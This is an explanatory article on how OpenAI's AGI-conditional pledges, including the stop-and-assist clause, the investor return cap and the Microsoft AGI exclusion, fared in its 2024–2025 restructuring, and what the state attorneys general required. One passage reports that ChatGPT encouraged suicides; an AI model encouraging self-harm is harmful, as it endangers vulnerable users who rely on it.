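# What became of OpenAI's AGI-conditional pledges in its 2024–2025 restructuring

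## What did OpenAI promise to do about AGI before the restructuring?

OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as AI that outdoes people at most paid work. From 2018 onward, the company tied several promises to the arrival of AGI. It promised to stop competing with a safer rival that was about to reach AGI first, to limit what investors could earn, and to exclude AGI from the licences it granted to Microsoft, its main commercial partner. OpenAI made the first promise as a charity and the others as a business controlled by a charity. In October 2025 it turned that business into a public benefit corporation, a type of for-profit company, and had to keep, rewrite or drop the promises.

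### A charity for "human-level AI"

OpenAI, Inc. was incorporated on 8 December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit corporation without stock. It announced itself three days later, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs and $1 billion in donor pledges (OpenAI, 2015). The founders wanted a leading laboratory that could "prioritize a good outcome for all over its own self-interest" once human-level AI came within reach. They were also worried about Google, which owned DeepMind, then the leading AI company. In May 2015 Altman had written in an email that if AI was coming anyway, someone other than Google should build it first. The email appears in *Not for Private Gain* (Hedley, Gandhi, Calvin and colleagues, 2025), an open letter in which lawyers, economists, AI researchers and former OpenAI staff opposed the later restructuring. By their count, OpenAI raised $130.5 million as a nonprofit, far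 less than the amount pledged.

Neither founding text mentions AGI. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with California's attorney general, includes the original certificate of incorporation, the founding document that a Delaware corporation files with the state. The certificate gives OpenAI's purpose as funding "research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence", open-sourcing the results "when applicable", and doing so for no one's private gain. In 2025, OpenAI told the same office that its founders had adopted the AGI mission at the start. That may describe what they had in mind, but the wording came later and appears in the certificate as amended on 23 April 2020. In *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) traced the mission statement through the nonprofit's tax returns. It referred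 to "digital intelligence" until 2021, then to "general-purpose artificial intelligence". Only the return for 2024 has the sentence about AGI benefiting all of humanity.

### The Charter and its definition of AGI

According to Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, the AGI mission took its familiar form in the Charter, a one-page statement of principles that OpenAI published in April 2018. He found the text unchanged since at least March 2019. The Charter begins with the mission, followed by four headings: broadly distributed benefits, long-term safety, technical leadership and cooperative orientation.

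OpenAI defines AGI in its Charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, a system must work largely on its own and do most economically valuable work better than people, but it need not be conscious or resemble a human mind. OpenAI did not specify how to count "most" work (by wages, hours or occupations), whether to include physical labour, or who does the measuring. These gaps do little harm in a statement of aims, but they matter much more when a contract depends on the date AGI arrives, which is Willison's complaint about the Microsoft deal.

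OpenAI added that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build safe and beneficial AGI. The Charter's best-known promise, the stop-and-assist clause, follows from this. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI promises to stop competing with that project and start helping it.

### The for-profit arm of 2019

Donations did not cover OpenAI's computing costs, and by 2018 its board had concluded that charity could not raise enough money. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI wrote that its language model GPT-3 (2020) took over 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1 (2018).

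On 11 March 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced OpenAI LP, a limited partnership. The nonprofit, as general partner, made the decisions. Investors and employees were limited partners, who contribute to a partnership and share in its gains. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake at any one time, and only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict, including decisions about payouts. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the partnership's duty to the Charter came first, even if they lost their money as a result. OpenAI's *Form 990* (2020), the nonprofit's tax return, reports that the cover sheet of the partnership agreement advised investors to think of their money in the spirit of a donation.

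OpenAI called the arrangement "capped-profit". Each limited partner negotiated a maximum return in advance, which for the first round was 100 times the investment. Anything above the maximum belonged to the nonprofit. Altman once explained the cap by saying that a successful AGI developer might capture "the light cone of all future value in the universe", and that no single group of investors should have that.

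When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI, in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license "pre-AGI technologies" to the company. OpenAI later said on its website that Microsoft's licences did not cover AGI and that the nonprofit's board would determine when OpenAI had attained it. VentureBeat's *OpenAI's six-member board will decide when we've attained AGI* and CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft* both quoted the passage.

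| Promise | Wording | Trigger | Who decides | Where OpenAI wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-and-assist clause | "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project" | A value-aligned, safety-conscious project nears AGI first; typically, better-than-even odds of success within two years | OpenAI names no one and leaves specifics to case-by-case agreements | The Charter (2018) |
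| Return cap | "Returns for our first round of investors are capped at 100x their investment" | A partner's payouts reach the agreed maximum, which OpenAI expected to exceed many times over if it succeeded | OpenAI and each partner set the cap; directors without a stake vote on payouts | Agreements with investors and employees; announcement of March 2019 |
| Exclusion of AGI from commercial licences | "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft" | OpenAI attains AGI | The nonprofit's board | An unpublished contract with Microsoft; OpenAI's website, as VentureBeat quoted it |
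| Power to declare AGI | "The board determines when we've attained AGI" | A system meets the definition of AGI | The nonprofit's board | OpenAI's website, as CryptoSlate quoted it |

Unlike the other pledges, the return cap was triggered by an amount of money. Its link to AGI was OpenAI's expectation that, if the company succeeded, it would create orders of magnitude more value than it owed to investors and staff.

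### Why promise so early?

OpenAI explained in its Charter that it made this pledge because it feared the last stretch before AGI would become a race without "time for adequate safety precautions". If two laboratories each expect to reach AGI within a year or two, a month of safety tests at one gives the other a month's lead. Both therefore have a reason to cut the tests short, even if both would prefer a slower pace. That pressure disappears if one drops out and lends its staff and computers to the other.

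Nobody in that position wants to be the one who drops out. In 2018 OpenAI could not know who would lead, and it had no outside investors waiting for a return, so the promise was easy to make, but it would become hard to keep when it was needed. Hedley and colleagues compare the 2019 structure to a sailor who binds himself to the mast, because OpenAI foresaw that investors' money would tempt it and tried to restrict its later choices. In that year's announcement, OpenAI repeated that it would merge with a value-aligned organisation to avoid a race, even if investors got nothing.

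These promises had two weaknesses from the start. First, under the heading of technical leadership, OpenAI wrote that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have any influence, which is a reason to keep racing. Second, although it declared itself committed to the mission "legally and personally", it reserved the right to "update our implementation as the world changes". A promise does little to bind OpenAI if OpenAI can undo it alone, so much depends on where it wrote each promise down and who else has power over it.

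### Principle, contract, certificate, charitable purpose

OpenAI's promises about AGI differ widely in how binding they are, which here means whether someone other than OpenAI can enforce them through a court, a regulator or a contract.

OpenAI wrote and published the Charter, and it can reinterpret or withdraw it. Critics may publicly hold the company to its words, and Altman said in 2018 that this was why OpenAI had published them, but publication does not ordinarily give a reader a right to sue. The 2019 agreements brought the Charter into contracts, but those contracts mainly protected OpenAI against its own investors, who would have had little basis for complaint if the mission reduced their returns. It is hard to see how a member of the public could have used them to make OpenAI stop competing.

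The return cap and the Microsoft exclusion were contract terms, which are firmer, though only between the parties. Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that "binding legal commitments" capped profits. The other party can sue if OpenAI breaks a term, but the two can also agree to delete it. Here the other parties were investors and Microsoft, who had the most to gain from deletion.

Provisions in a certificate of incorporation limit what a corporation has the power to do. Hedley and colleagues cite *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 Delaware ruling under which an act that clearly threatens a charitable corporation's goals is *ultra vires* (beyond its powers) and so has no legal force. But the directors whom OpenAI's certificate restrained could vote to change it. Under the nonprofit's early bylaws, the directors, seven at most, were also its only members, and the members voted on amendments.

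Another constraint is the charitable purpose, which attaches to the charity's money and property. The 2015 certificate "irrevocably dedicated" the nonprofit's property to its stated purposes, and Hedley and colleagues argue that a charity may use contributions only for the purposes for which it received them. On that view, a new certificate does not release existing assets from the old purposes. The public is the beneficiary but seldom has standing to sue, so the state acts for it. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI states that the office has "primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts" and for protecting their assets. The reach of the purpose is disputed. OpenAI denied in its 2025 letter that it had breached any charitable trust, and a purpose as broad as benefiting humanity leaves directors much room for judgement. To enforce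 the stop-and-assist clause this way, an attorney general would have to show that ignoring it betrayed the mission, which is harder than showing that a term was broken.

### What a public benefit corporation is

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company with shareholders, ordinary stock and a public benefit written into its certificate. Directors of a conventional company mainly serve the shareholders' financial interests. As OpenAI explained in its 2025 letter, directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation must balance those interests against the stated benefit and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. OpenAI's stated benefit is the AGI mission.

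The duty to "balance" interests distinguishes the new company from a charity, whose directors may consider investors only so far as that serves the mission. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes the company as "required to advance its stated mission", which is true but omits this balancing. According to The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission* (2026), by a scholar of nonprofit governance, the board decides how to weigh the interests. Hedley and colleagues add that only shareholders can sue over the balance, and shareholders will usually want it to favor profit.

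They objected to a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit did not control. In December 2024, OpenAI's *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission* proposed such a corporation, which would "run and control" the business while the nonprofit did charitable work in fields such as health care and education. In May 2025, OpenAI dropped that part of the plan and kept the nonprofit in control (OpenAI, 2025). The company that emerged in October, OpenAI Group PBC, therefore has both shareholders to satisfy and a charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, that appoints and can remove its directors. The two boards have almost all the same members.

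### Timeline, 2015 to 2026

- 8 December 2015: OpenAI, Inc. incorporates in Delaware as a nonprofit.
- 11 December 2015: The founders announce OpenAI, with $1 billion in pledges.
- February 2018: Musk leaves the nonprofit's board.
- April 2018: OpenAI publishes the Charter.
- 11 March 2019: OpenAI announces its capped-profit arm.
- 22 July 2019: OpenAI announces Microsoft's investment and a plan to license it "pre-AGI" technology.
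- 23 April 2020: The nonprofit amends its certificate, which in this version contains the AGI mission.
- May 2023: Altman testifies to the Senate that AGI is "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern".
- November 2023: The nonprofit's board removes Altman as chief executive, then reinstates him.
- 2024: Musk sues OpenAI for abandoning its nonprofit promise.
- Late 2024: Investors provide $6.6 billion that becomes debt unless OpenAI converts to a more conventional company, according to The Conversation.
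- December 2024: OpenAI proposes a public benefit corporation outside the nonprofit's control.
- April 2025: Hedley and colleagues ask the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan.
- 5 May 2025: OpenAI announces that the nonprofit will stay in control.
- 27 October 2025: California's attorney general and the nonprofit sign their memorandum.
- 28 October 2025: OpenAI announces its new structure, in which the nonprofit holds 26% of the PBC and Microsoft roughly 27%.
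- 27 April 2026: OpenAI and Microsoft revise their contract; Willison concludes that the AGI clause is dead.
- 18 May 2026: A jury rejects Musk's claims because he sued too late, and he announces an appeal, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026).
- 3 June 2026: OpenAI (2026) restates the AGI mission in its public policy agenda.
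- 9 September 2026: Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, joins the nonprofit's board, according to the advocacy page *OpenAI Report Card* (2026).
- 30 November 2026: Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, propose shared safety standards and limits on superintelligence in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

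## What did the attorneys general require in exchange for not objecting?

To turn its business into a public benefit corporation (the PBC), OpenAI needed two attorneys general not to object: Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and Rob Bonta of California, where it works and holds assets. Both agreed not to object in October 2025, after OpenAI accepted about twenty conditions. The conditions let the nonprofit choose the PBC's directors and make the final decisions on safety. They do not restore the cap on returns or the nonprofit's exclusive control of AGI. Only one condition, on the Charter, includes a promise that AGI would trigger.

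### Why two state officials had a say

A state attorney general oversees a charity on behalf of the people it exists to serve. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies those people, in OpenAI's case, as "all of humanity". California Attorney General Rob Bonta's authority comes from a state statute on charitable trustees and fundraisers, which his memorandum with OpenAI cites as covering charities from other states that do business or hold assets in California.

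Neither attorney general has this kind of power over an ordinary company. Tyler Whitmer, a litigator who founded Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and helped write the Not For Private Gain letters against the restructuring, explained why OpenAI was different in 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a podcast episode recorded in November 2025. The attorneys general could police the nonprofit's directors, who managed the business, so they had power over the business too. Ending the nonprofit's control would also have ended most of that power.

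States seldom intervene at this level. Jennings's spokesperson, Mat Marshall, said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company* (2025) that such cases usually concern the business activities of nonprofit hospitals. Lawfare considered the arrangement itself a flaw, because a decision with consequences for AGI depended on how two state officials interpreted one laboratory's articles of incorporation.

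### From the December plan to the October agreement

Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024 in response to news that OpenAI planned to convert. She hired the law firm Pillsbury Winthrop Shaw Pittman and the financial adviser Moelis & Company. Bonta said his own investigation lasted a year and a half (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025).

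OpenAI's December 2024 plan would have left the nonprofit a minority shareholder with no other control over the business. Whitmer found it unnerving that nothing in the announcement connected the nonprofit's future charitable work with AI safety. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) points out that OpenAI had not committed to giving the new company the AGI mission either.

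On 9 April 2025, a coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. On 17 April, Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee, and his co-signatories sent both attorneys general Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*. It made the charitable-purpose argument and warned that the plan would weaken the officials' ability to protect the public.

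OpenAI reversed course on 5 May and announced that the nonprofit would keep control. The Delaware Department of Justice attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta, and OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, has acknowledged that the company revised its plan in discussion with them. Whitmer thinks the public campaign gave the two offices the confidence to take on a rich opponent. OpenAI conceded nothing to the petitioners, writing to Bonta on 15 May that the coalition's petition rested on "serious misconceptions".

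The Not For Private Gain group considered the reversal incomplete. Its letter of 12 May (Not For Private Gain, 2025) argued that a nonprofit could control a PBC and still be unable to make it put the mission first. By default, a director chosen by the nonprofit has the same duty to balance interests as one chosen by investors. If the nonprofit fired a director for favouring profit, her replacement would face the same facts under the same duty and might have to make the same choice. The group therefore asked for a certificate of incorporation that ranked the mission and the Charter above every other interest. It also wanted either stronger powers for the nonprofit's board or some other independent means of enforcement.

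Relations with the attorneys general worsened in September 2025, when they wrote to OpenAI's board after reports that ChatGPT had encouraged suicides, calling the deaths "unacceptable". Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, a newsletter account published on the day of the final announcement, quotes their warning that the charitable mission obliged OpenAI to deploy AI safely and that their offices would enforce this. OpenAI gave California formal notice of the recapitalization on 10 and 13 October. The nonprofit and Bonta's office finalized the California memorandum on 27 October, and Jennings issued the Delaware statement the next day. According to *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*, Delaware approved the PBC's certificate of incorporation at 8:07 that morning.

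Not For Private Gain (2026) compared the California memorandum with the Delaware statement paragraph by paragraph and found a Delaware counterpart for nearly every California condition. Only the California memorandum requires OpenAI to keep both headquarters in the state and has the nonprofit acknowledge that it holds charitable assets there for the benefit of Californians. The two documents differ more in form. California's is an agreement that ends only if both parties consent in writing, while Delaware's is a unilateral statement by the attorney general that she does not object, subject to conditions.

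### Who chooses the directors

The nonprofit controls the PBC through its Class N stock. Paragraph 2 of the California memorandum gives the nonprofit's board "sole power and authority" to appoint the PBC's directors, but only "power and authority" to remove them. The removal power isn't exclusive because, as Not For Private Gain reads Article V of the PBC's certificate of incorporation, a two-thirds vote of the shareholders can also remove a director, although shareholders other than the nonprofit may not remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Obsolete listed both powers as the nonprofit's alone, but the memorandum doesn't say that about removal.

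The loophole is narrow for now because the nonprofit owns 26% of the ordinary shares. If the two-thirds threshold applies to all ordinary shares, investors who wanted to remove a director against the nonprofit's wishes would need about nine-tenths of the remaining votes. Issuing new shares could weaken that protection by diluting the nonprofit's stake.

Paragraph 7 protects the arrangement against later rewriting. The PBC needs the nonprofit's written approval to:

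- change its governance guidelines;
- change the article that contains its mission;
- sell the company or its material assets;
- issue more Class N stock;
- create other shares that vote on directors, apart from certain ordinary stock;
- amend its certificate or bylaws in ways that single out the Class N holder for harm.

These approval rights also appear in Article IV of the certificate. They last only as long as the nonprofit holds the stock, and under paragraph 2, the nonprofit's own board decides whether to give that stock up.

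The nonprofit's board is the weak point because in October 2025 its members were nearly the same as the PBC's. Only Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, sat on the nonprofit's board but not the PBC's. Paragraph 14 requires at least one more director to serve only on the nonprofit's board within a year, and paragraph 21 requires annual training for everyone who serves on both. Not For Private Gain warns that if the shared directors are loyal mainly to the company, the nonprofit's power to hire and fire them is "effectively meaningless". Todor Markov, another former OpenAI employee, was less pessimistic, noting that the shared directors still owe a duty to the mission when they act for the nonprofit and that the attorneys general can hold them to it.

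Paragraph 15 also requires most of the PBC's directors to be independent, but lets the board decide who qualifies. By Obsolete's count, four of the eight directors might fail a strict test of independence. Altman is an employee, and Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Adebayo Ogunlesi run businesses that buy from OpenAI or could gain from its success.

### The mission and the rule on safety decisions

Under paragraph 3, the PBC's mission must be identical to the nonprofit's, and the PBC's certificate of incorporation includes that mission. In the California text, the nonprofit's mission will remain what it is "as of the Recapitalization", while the Delaware department's summary has it remaining in place after the recapitalization, which sounds more lasting. Any later change to the PBC's mission would need the nonprofit's approval and notice to the attorneys general. A change to the nonprofit's own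 mission is not on the list of events that require notice, although the law on charitable purposes would still apply.

Paragraph 4 requires the PBC to publish the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". The Delaware department's version mentions the PBC using those principles as well as publishing them. An attorney in Jennings's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got", but the PBC's certificate does not incorporate the Charter, so its legal weight is debatable.

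The condition in paragraph 8 of the California document departs furthest from ordinary company law. On safety and security issues, the PBC's board must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests or any other interests. Paragraph 6 of the Delaware statement contains almost the same sentence. Both attorneys general required OpenAI to put the rule in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain says it appears in Article III.

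The rule's place in the certificate of incorporation matters because Delaware law allows a certificate to alter a board's usual powers, and a director who ignores it breaks the company's own founding rules. The nonprofit must also approve any change to the article containing the rule. The May letter had asked for the mission to come first in every decision, and the group obtained this for one class of decisions. In all others, the PBC's directors still balance the mission against other interests. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for leaving out lobbying, where the company's commercial interests may also conflict with the mission.

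Much therefore depends on the meaning of "safety and security", which neither attorney general's text defines. Both texts include in it everything that members of the Safety and Security Committee do in that role, so the committee can probably widen the category by taking up a subject. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Whitmer, observed that if the members have full discretion over the meaning, they could place almost any constraint on OpenAI's releases. The PBC's management could argue for a narrower meaning.

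### The committee that can halt a release

The Safety and Security Committee is a committee of the nonprofit's board. In October 2025 its members were Kolter, D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and the lawyer Nicole Seligman. Three paragraphs of the California memorandum cover the committee.

Under paragraph 9, the committee oversees safety and security processes in the development and deployment of models. The nonprofit and the PBC must also sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions in this area, and OpenAI must send that contract to California's attorney general. The right must be "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization", a standard that outsiders cannot check. A resolution of the nonprofit's board dated 15 September 2024 sets out the committee's powers, but OpenAI had not published it when Not For Private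 Gain assessed the deal.

Under paragraph 10, the committee's chair may not sit on the PBC's board but may attend all of its meetings and receive its papers. The attorneys general agreed that Kolter would be the first chair under the new structure.

Under paragraph 11, the committee may require measures to reduce a risk and can go as far as stopping a model's release, even if the model is within the risk thresholds that apply to it. OpenAI sets such thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide whether a model is safe to release. The paragraph is less clear about what happens before release. Halting a release is the strongest measure listed, so any power to stop a training run would have to come from the general wording about mitigation or the approval right in paragraph 9.

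It is uncertain whether four part-time directors would block a product worth billions. Whitmer thought the team was a good one but said having to do the job without staff would be a "big failure mode." Three of the four also sat on the PBC's board. The nonprofit also has a financial reason to hurry, because part of its payment is a warrant for extra shares that depends on the PBC's share value rising tenfold within fifteen years. Paragraph 13 helps somewhat by requiring the PBC to give the nonprofit the staff, technology and services it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides.

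### What OpenAI must report

Under paragraph 17, the PBC must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. Delaware does not ordinarily require this of public benefit corporations. Paragraph 18 requires members of the nonprofit's Mission & Strategy Committee to be available for private meetings with California's attorney general twice a year, and senior members of the PBC to be available every quarter.

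Paragraph 19 requires the nonprofit to give the attorney general written notice at least 21 days before it consents to a change of control of the PBC, a change to the PBC's mission, a reduction in the Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of California. The attorney general may hire experts to examine the proposal and charge the nonprofit for them, and a notice that omits material facts does not count as filed. Giving up the Class N stock would be hard to describe as anything other than a change of control, though the paragraph does not list it by name.

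The memorandum's notice period gives the attorney general's office time to study a change, but the memorandum does not expressly empower the office to forbid one. It does reserve the attorney general's other legal rights. The notice requirement is looser for changes to the Safety and Security Committee's authority, for which paragraph 11 calls for "advance notice" without specifying a number of days.

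### Which conditions depend on AGI?

The California memorandum uses the term AGI in three places: a preamble about California's talent, the paragraph on what the committee's chair may see, and a paragraph on risks to "teens and others". The last two also refer to "AI" in general, so OpenAI's duties are the same whether or not a system qualifies as AGI. The memorandum does not define AGI or make anyone responsible for declaring that it has arrived.

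| Condition | California paragraph | Delaware paragraph | Role of AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit appoints and can remove PBC directors | 2 | 1 | None |
| PBC and nonprofit share one mission | 3 | 2 | The mission concerns AGI, but the duty applies now |
| PBC publishes the Charter | 4 | 3 | The stop-and-assist clause applies when a rival nears AGI |
| Nonprofit approves major changes | 7 | 5 | None |
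| Directors weigh only the mission on safety and security | 8 | 6 | None |
| Committee oversees safety and has an approval right | 9 | 7 | None |
| Committee's chair stays off the PBC board and sees its safety information | 10 | 8 | California names it beside AI |
| Committee can halt releases | 11 | 9 | None |
| OpenAI reduces risks to teens and others | 12 | 10 | California names it beside AI |
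| PBC reports publicly each year | 17 | 15 | None |
| Leaders meet the attorney general's office | 18 | 16 | None |
| Nonprofit gives 21 days' notice of major changes | 19 | 17 | None |

These requirements apply whether or not OpenAI has reached AGI. This avoids a problem with its older promises, which depended on an event that the company had defined loosely and could dispute. The committee can use the same power to stop a chatbot that harms teenagers or a system able to do most human work. But reaching AGI would bring no extra protection, because the directors' duties, the committee's powers and the reporting schedule would all stay the same.

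### What the conditions leave out

The attorneys general did not preserve two promises from the old structure. One was the return cap, which OpenAI had said in May it would remove. The nonprofit received shares and the warrant in exchange for the cap.

The other was the nonprofit's authority over AGI. Because Microsoft's licence excluded AGI, OpenAI could in principle have built it and declined to sell it. Not For Private Gain finds that the nonprofit now has no right to govern AGI beyond its say over safety and its power over directors. The group called this "a poignant loss" but accepted that such a right would be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's hopes of going public.

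A power to stop unsafe releases does not replace that right. If OpenAI builds a system that meets its definition of AGI and the Safety and Security Committee finds the safeguards sound, the committee has no obvious ground for objecting that the profits will go to investors or that one company will hold too much economic power. Both objections concern who benefits, which the mission covers, but outside safety and security the PBC's directors may weigh such concerns against shareholders' interests.

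### How the attorneys general and their critics judged the result

Jennings had three aims, which were to keep commercial interests from diluting the public safety mission, to keep the nonprofit in control of the PBC, and to have the nonprofit treated fairly, both financially and in access to technology. She said the commitments required "primacy for safety and security". Bonta said his office had secured concessions to ensure that charitable assets served their intended purpose and that OpenAI put safety first and stayed in California. Their claims about safety are the strongest, because the certificate of incorporation supports them. It is harder to say that the mission as a whole has primacy, because so many decisions remain subject to balancing.

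Whitmer thought the deal was clearly better than the December 2024 plan, harder to defend when compared with the structure it replaced, and "just a bad deal compared to what OpenAI should have been". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, condemned the financial terms but was "reasonably happy" with the control provisions, which he thought would, if they lasted, matter more than the nonprofit's share of the profits. He would have liked the nonprofit to have direct power to hire and fire the chief executive, and he doubted that the board, which he regarded as captured by Altman, would use the powers it had.

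Robert Weissman, co-president of the advocacy group Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* had urged both officials to reject the plan, arguing that OpenAI had plainly functioned as a for-profit company since at least November 2023. Weissman's objection is difficult to answer from the documents, because a board may not use the powers they give it.

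Obsolete questioned whether the attorneys general had applied the right test. Legal experts had told the newsletter that OpenAI should have had to prove that restructuring would serve its mission better than keeping its existing structure. Neither attorney general announced such a finding. The California memorandum relies instead on OpenAI's representations, including one that the deal was fair or reasonable to the nonprofit "from a financial point of view".

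The newsletter suggested that politics explained the difference, since both attorneys general are elected and OpenAI had become too large to confront lightly. Altman said he had assured Bonta that OpenAI would not threaten to leave California if sued, but The Wall Street Journal had reported that executives discussed leaving. OpenAI's promise to keep its headquarters in the state became paragraph 1 of the memorandum.

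## What happened to the limit on investors' returns?

OpenAI removed the cap on investors' returns in October 2025 and did not replace it with another limit. In exchange for its right to everything above the cap, the nonprofit received 26% of the PBC's ordinary shares and a warrant for more. The nonprofit is now a very rich charity, but whether it got a fair price depends on how much OpenAI eventually earns and on cap terms that OpenAI has not disclosed. The nonprofit is probably better off with shares if OpenAI does moderately well, but it is much worse off if OpenAI earns a fortune on the scale it imagined in 2019.

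### How the cap worked

First-round investors could collect at most 100 times what they put in, so a $10 million investment could return up to $1 billion. Anything above that went to the nonprofit.

Later investors had lower caps. The forum post *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”* reports that Altman said in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now", apparently meaning for new investors. This is reasonable because a company worth $100 billion is a safer investment than one worth $1 billion and has less room to grow a hundredfold. The post describes how the arrangement applied to employees as unclear.

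Before the restructuring, investors held convertible interests rather than ordinary stock, and US accounting rules class those interests as liabilities, according to a Financial Times passage in Pixel Envy's *Credit Where Credit Is Due*. As OpenAI's valuation rose, it had to record the increase in the interests' value as a cost, which added roughly $30 billion to its reported loss for 2025.

OpenAI has not disclosed the details of the caps it removed, as Not For Private Gain pointed out in November 2025. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate the total that investors and employees could have collected before the nonprofit received the rest. Any estimate of what the nonprofit gave up depends on that total.

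### The cap was due to rise each year

The Information and The Economist reported in 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* cites both reports and adds that OpenAI had not acknowledged the change. Reports from two established outlets are decent evidence, but the outlets may have shared a source, and no published contract confirms the figure.

If the 20% annual rise compounds, a cap of 100 times the investment becomes about 250 times after five years and about 620 times after ten. The nonprofit would receive money only if the profits due to investors grew faster than their caps, so a long wait for profits would favour the investors. If the reports are right, OpenAI agreed two years before the restructuring to give away part of the nonprofit's potential windfall, and did not announce it.

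### Why a limit in dollars was a promise about AGI

The cap was tied to AGI only loosely, in that OpenAI expected AGI to produce the returns that would exceed it. Few ordinary businesses return 100 times an early investment, and almost none do so after raising billions.

The cap on investors' returns was easier to apply than OpenAI's other promises about AGI, because an accountant can tell when an investor has received 100 times what she put in.

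The cap became less connected to AGI as the multiples fell. A hypothetical investor who bought in at the $157 billion valuation of October 2024, with a cap of nine times her investment, would reach the cap at a company value of about $1.4 trillion, ignoring later share issues. By November 2026 investors were valuing OpenAI at $1.25 trillion. The cap applied to payouts rather than valuations, but a late investor with a low multiple could still expect it to cost her money even if OpenAI became no more than a very successful software company.

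### Investors made their money conditional

In September 2024, Altman told staff that OpenAI would become a more traditional for-profit company the following year. The $6.6 billion that investors provided in late 2024 would become debt if OpenAI did not convert, and a company has to repay its lenders, while it can go years without owing its shareholders anything. When OpenAI published its plan in December, Fortune (2024) described the company's unusual structure as an obstacle to raising more money.

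By October 2025, according to Obsolete, OpenAI would have had to repay $26.6 billion if it had failed to satisfy investors, who approved the restructuring in return for an end to the caps. That is $20 billion more than OpenAI raised in its 2024 round, so later investments presumably had similar conditions. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, approved the remaining $22.5 billion of its investment as the restructuring closed.

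It is unclear whether OpenAI needed to agree to this. It told California's attorney general that "many potential investors" in its recent rounds had declined to invest because of its nonprofit governance. Luigi Zingales, a University of Chicago finance professor who criticized the restructuring, replied in effect that a cap of 100 times hardly limits a company's ability to raise funds. He was right about the first round, but later investors had lower caps. OpenAI's claim also has a gap. Investors who disliked nonprofit control did not necessarily object to the cap, and OpenAI had raised billions with both in place.

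OpenAI also helped create the financial pressure to restructure by accepting money it would have to repay if it didn't. It could then present the change as a necessity.

### Altman's argument for ordinary stock

When OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control, Altman explained why the company would still remove the cap on investors' returns. He wrote that the capped structure had made sense when it looked as though there might be "one dominant AGI effort", but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". OpenAI would move to a "normal capital structure where everyone has stock", a change he called a simplification and not a sale.

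His reasoning is plausible, though incomplete. If only one company had AGI, it could charge almost anything, and a cap would stop a small group of investors from keeping the proceeds. If several companies had it, competition would lower prices and spread the benefits among customers. The cap would then protect the public against an unlikely outcome while complicating every fundraising round.

But if competition keeps returns low, investors lose little by leaving the cap in place. Obsolete argued that they would have reason to fight for its removal only if they now saw a real chance of reaching it. This is the better argument, but it needs two qualifications. Claims with different caps are awkward to price and trade, so even an investor who never expected to reach the cap might prefer plain stock. Late investors with a low cap could also reach it in a competitive market. Neither is a reason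 for the public to bear the cost of the change, so the payment to the nonprofit matters a great deal.

### The nonprofit's stake

Before the restructuring, the nonprofit had a right to all profits above the caps. It also held about 2% of the equity, according to a 2023 news report cited in Not For Private Gain. In January 2025 the press reported that OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit a stake worth about $30 billion, which Not For Private Gain puts at 9% to 19% of the company, depending on the valuation used. Obsolete had predicted a payment in the tens of billions. It conceded that the final figure was higher and attributed the difference to the sharp rise in OpenAI's valuation.

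In the final deal, OpenAI valued the nonprofit's 26% at about $130 billion, which implies a value of $500 billion for the whole company. Employees, former employees and investors other than Microsoft received 47%. All shareholders own the same type of stock and share in any increase in the company's value in proportion to their holdings, with no cap.

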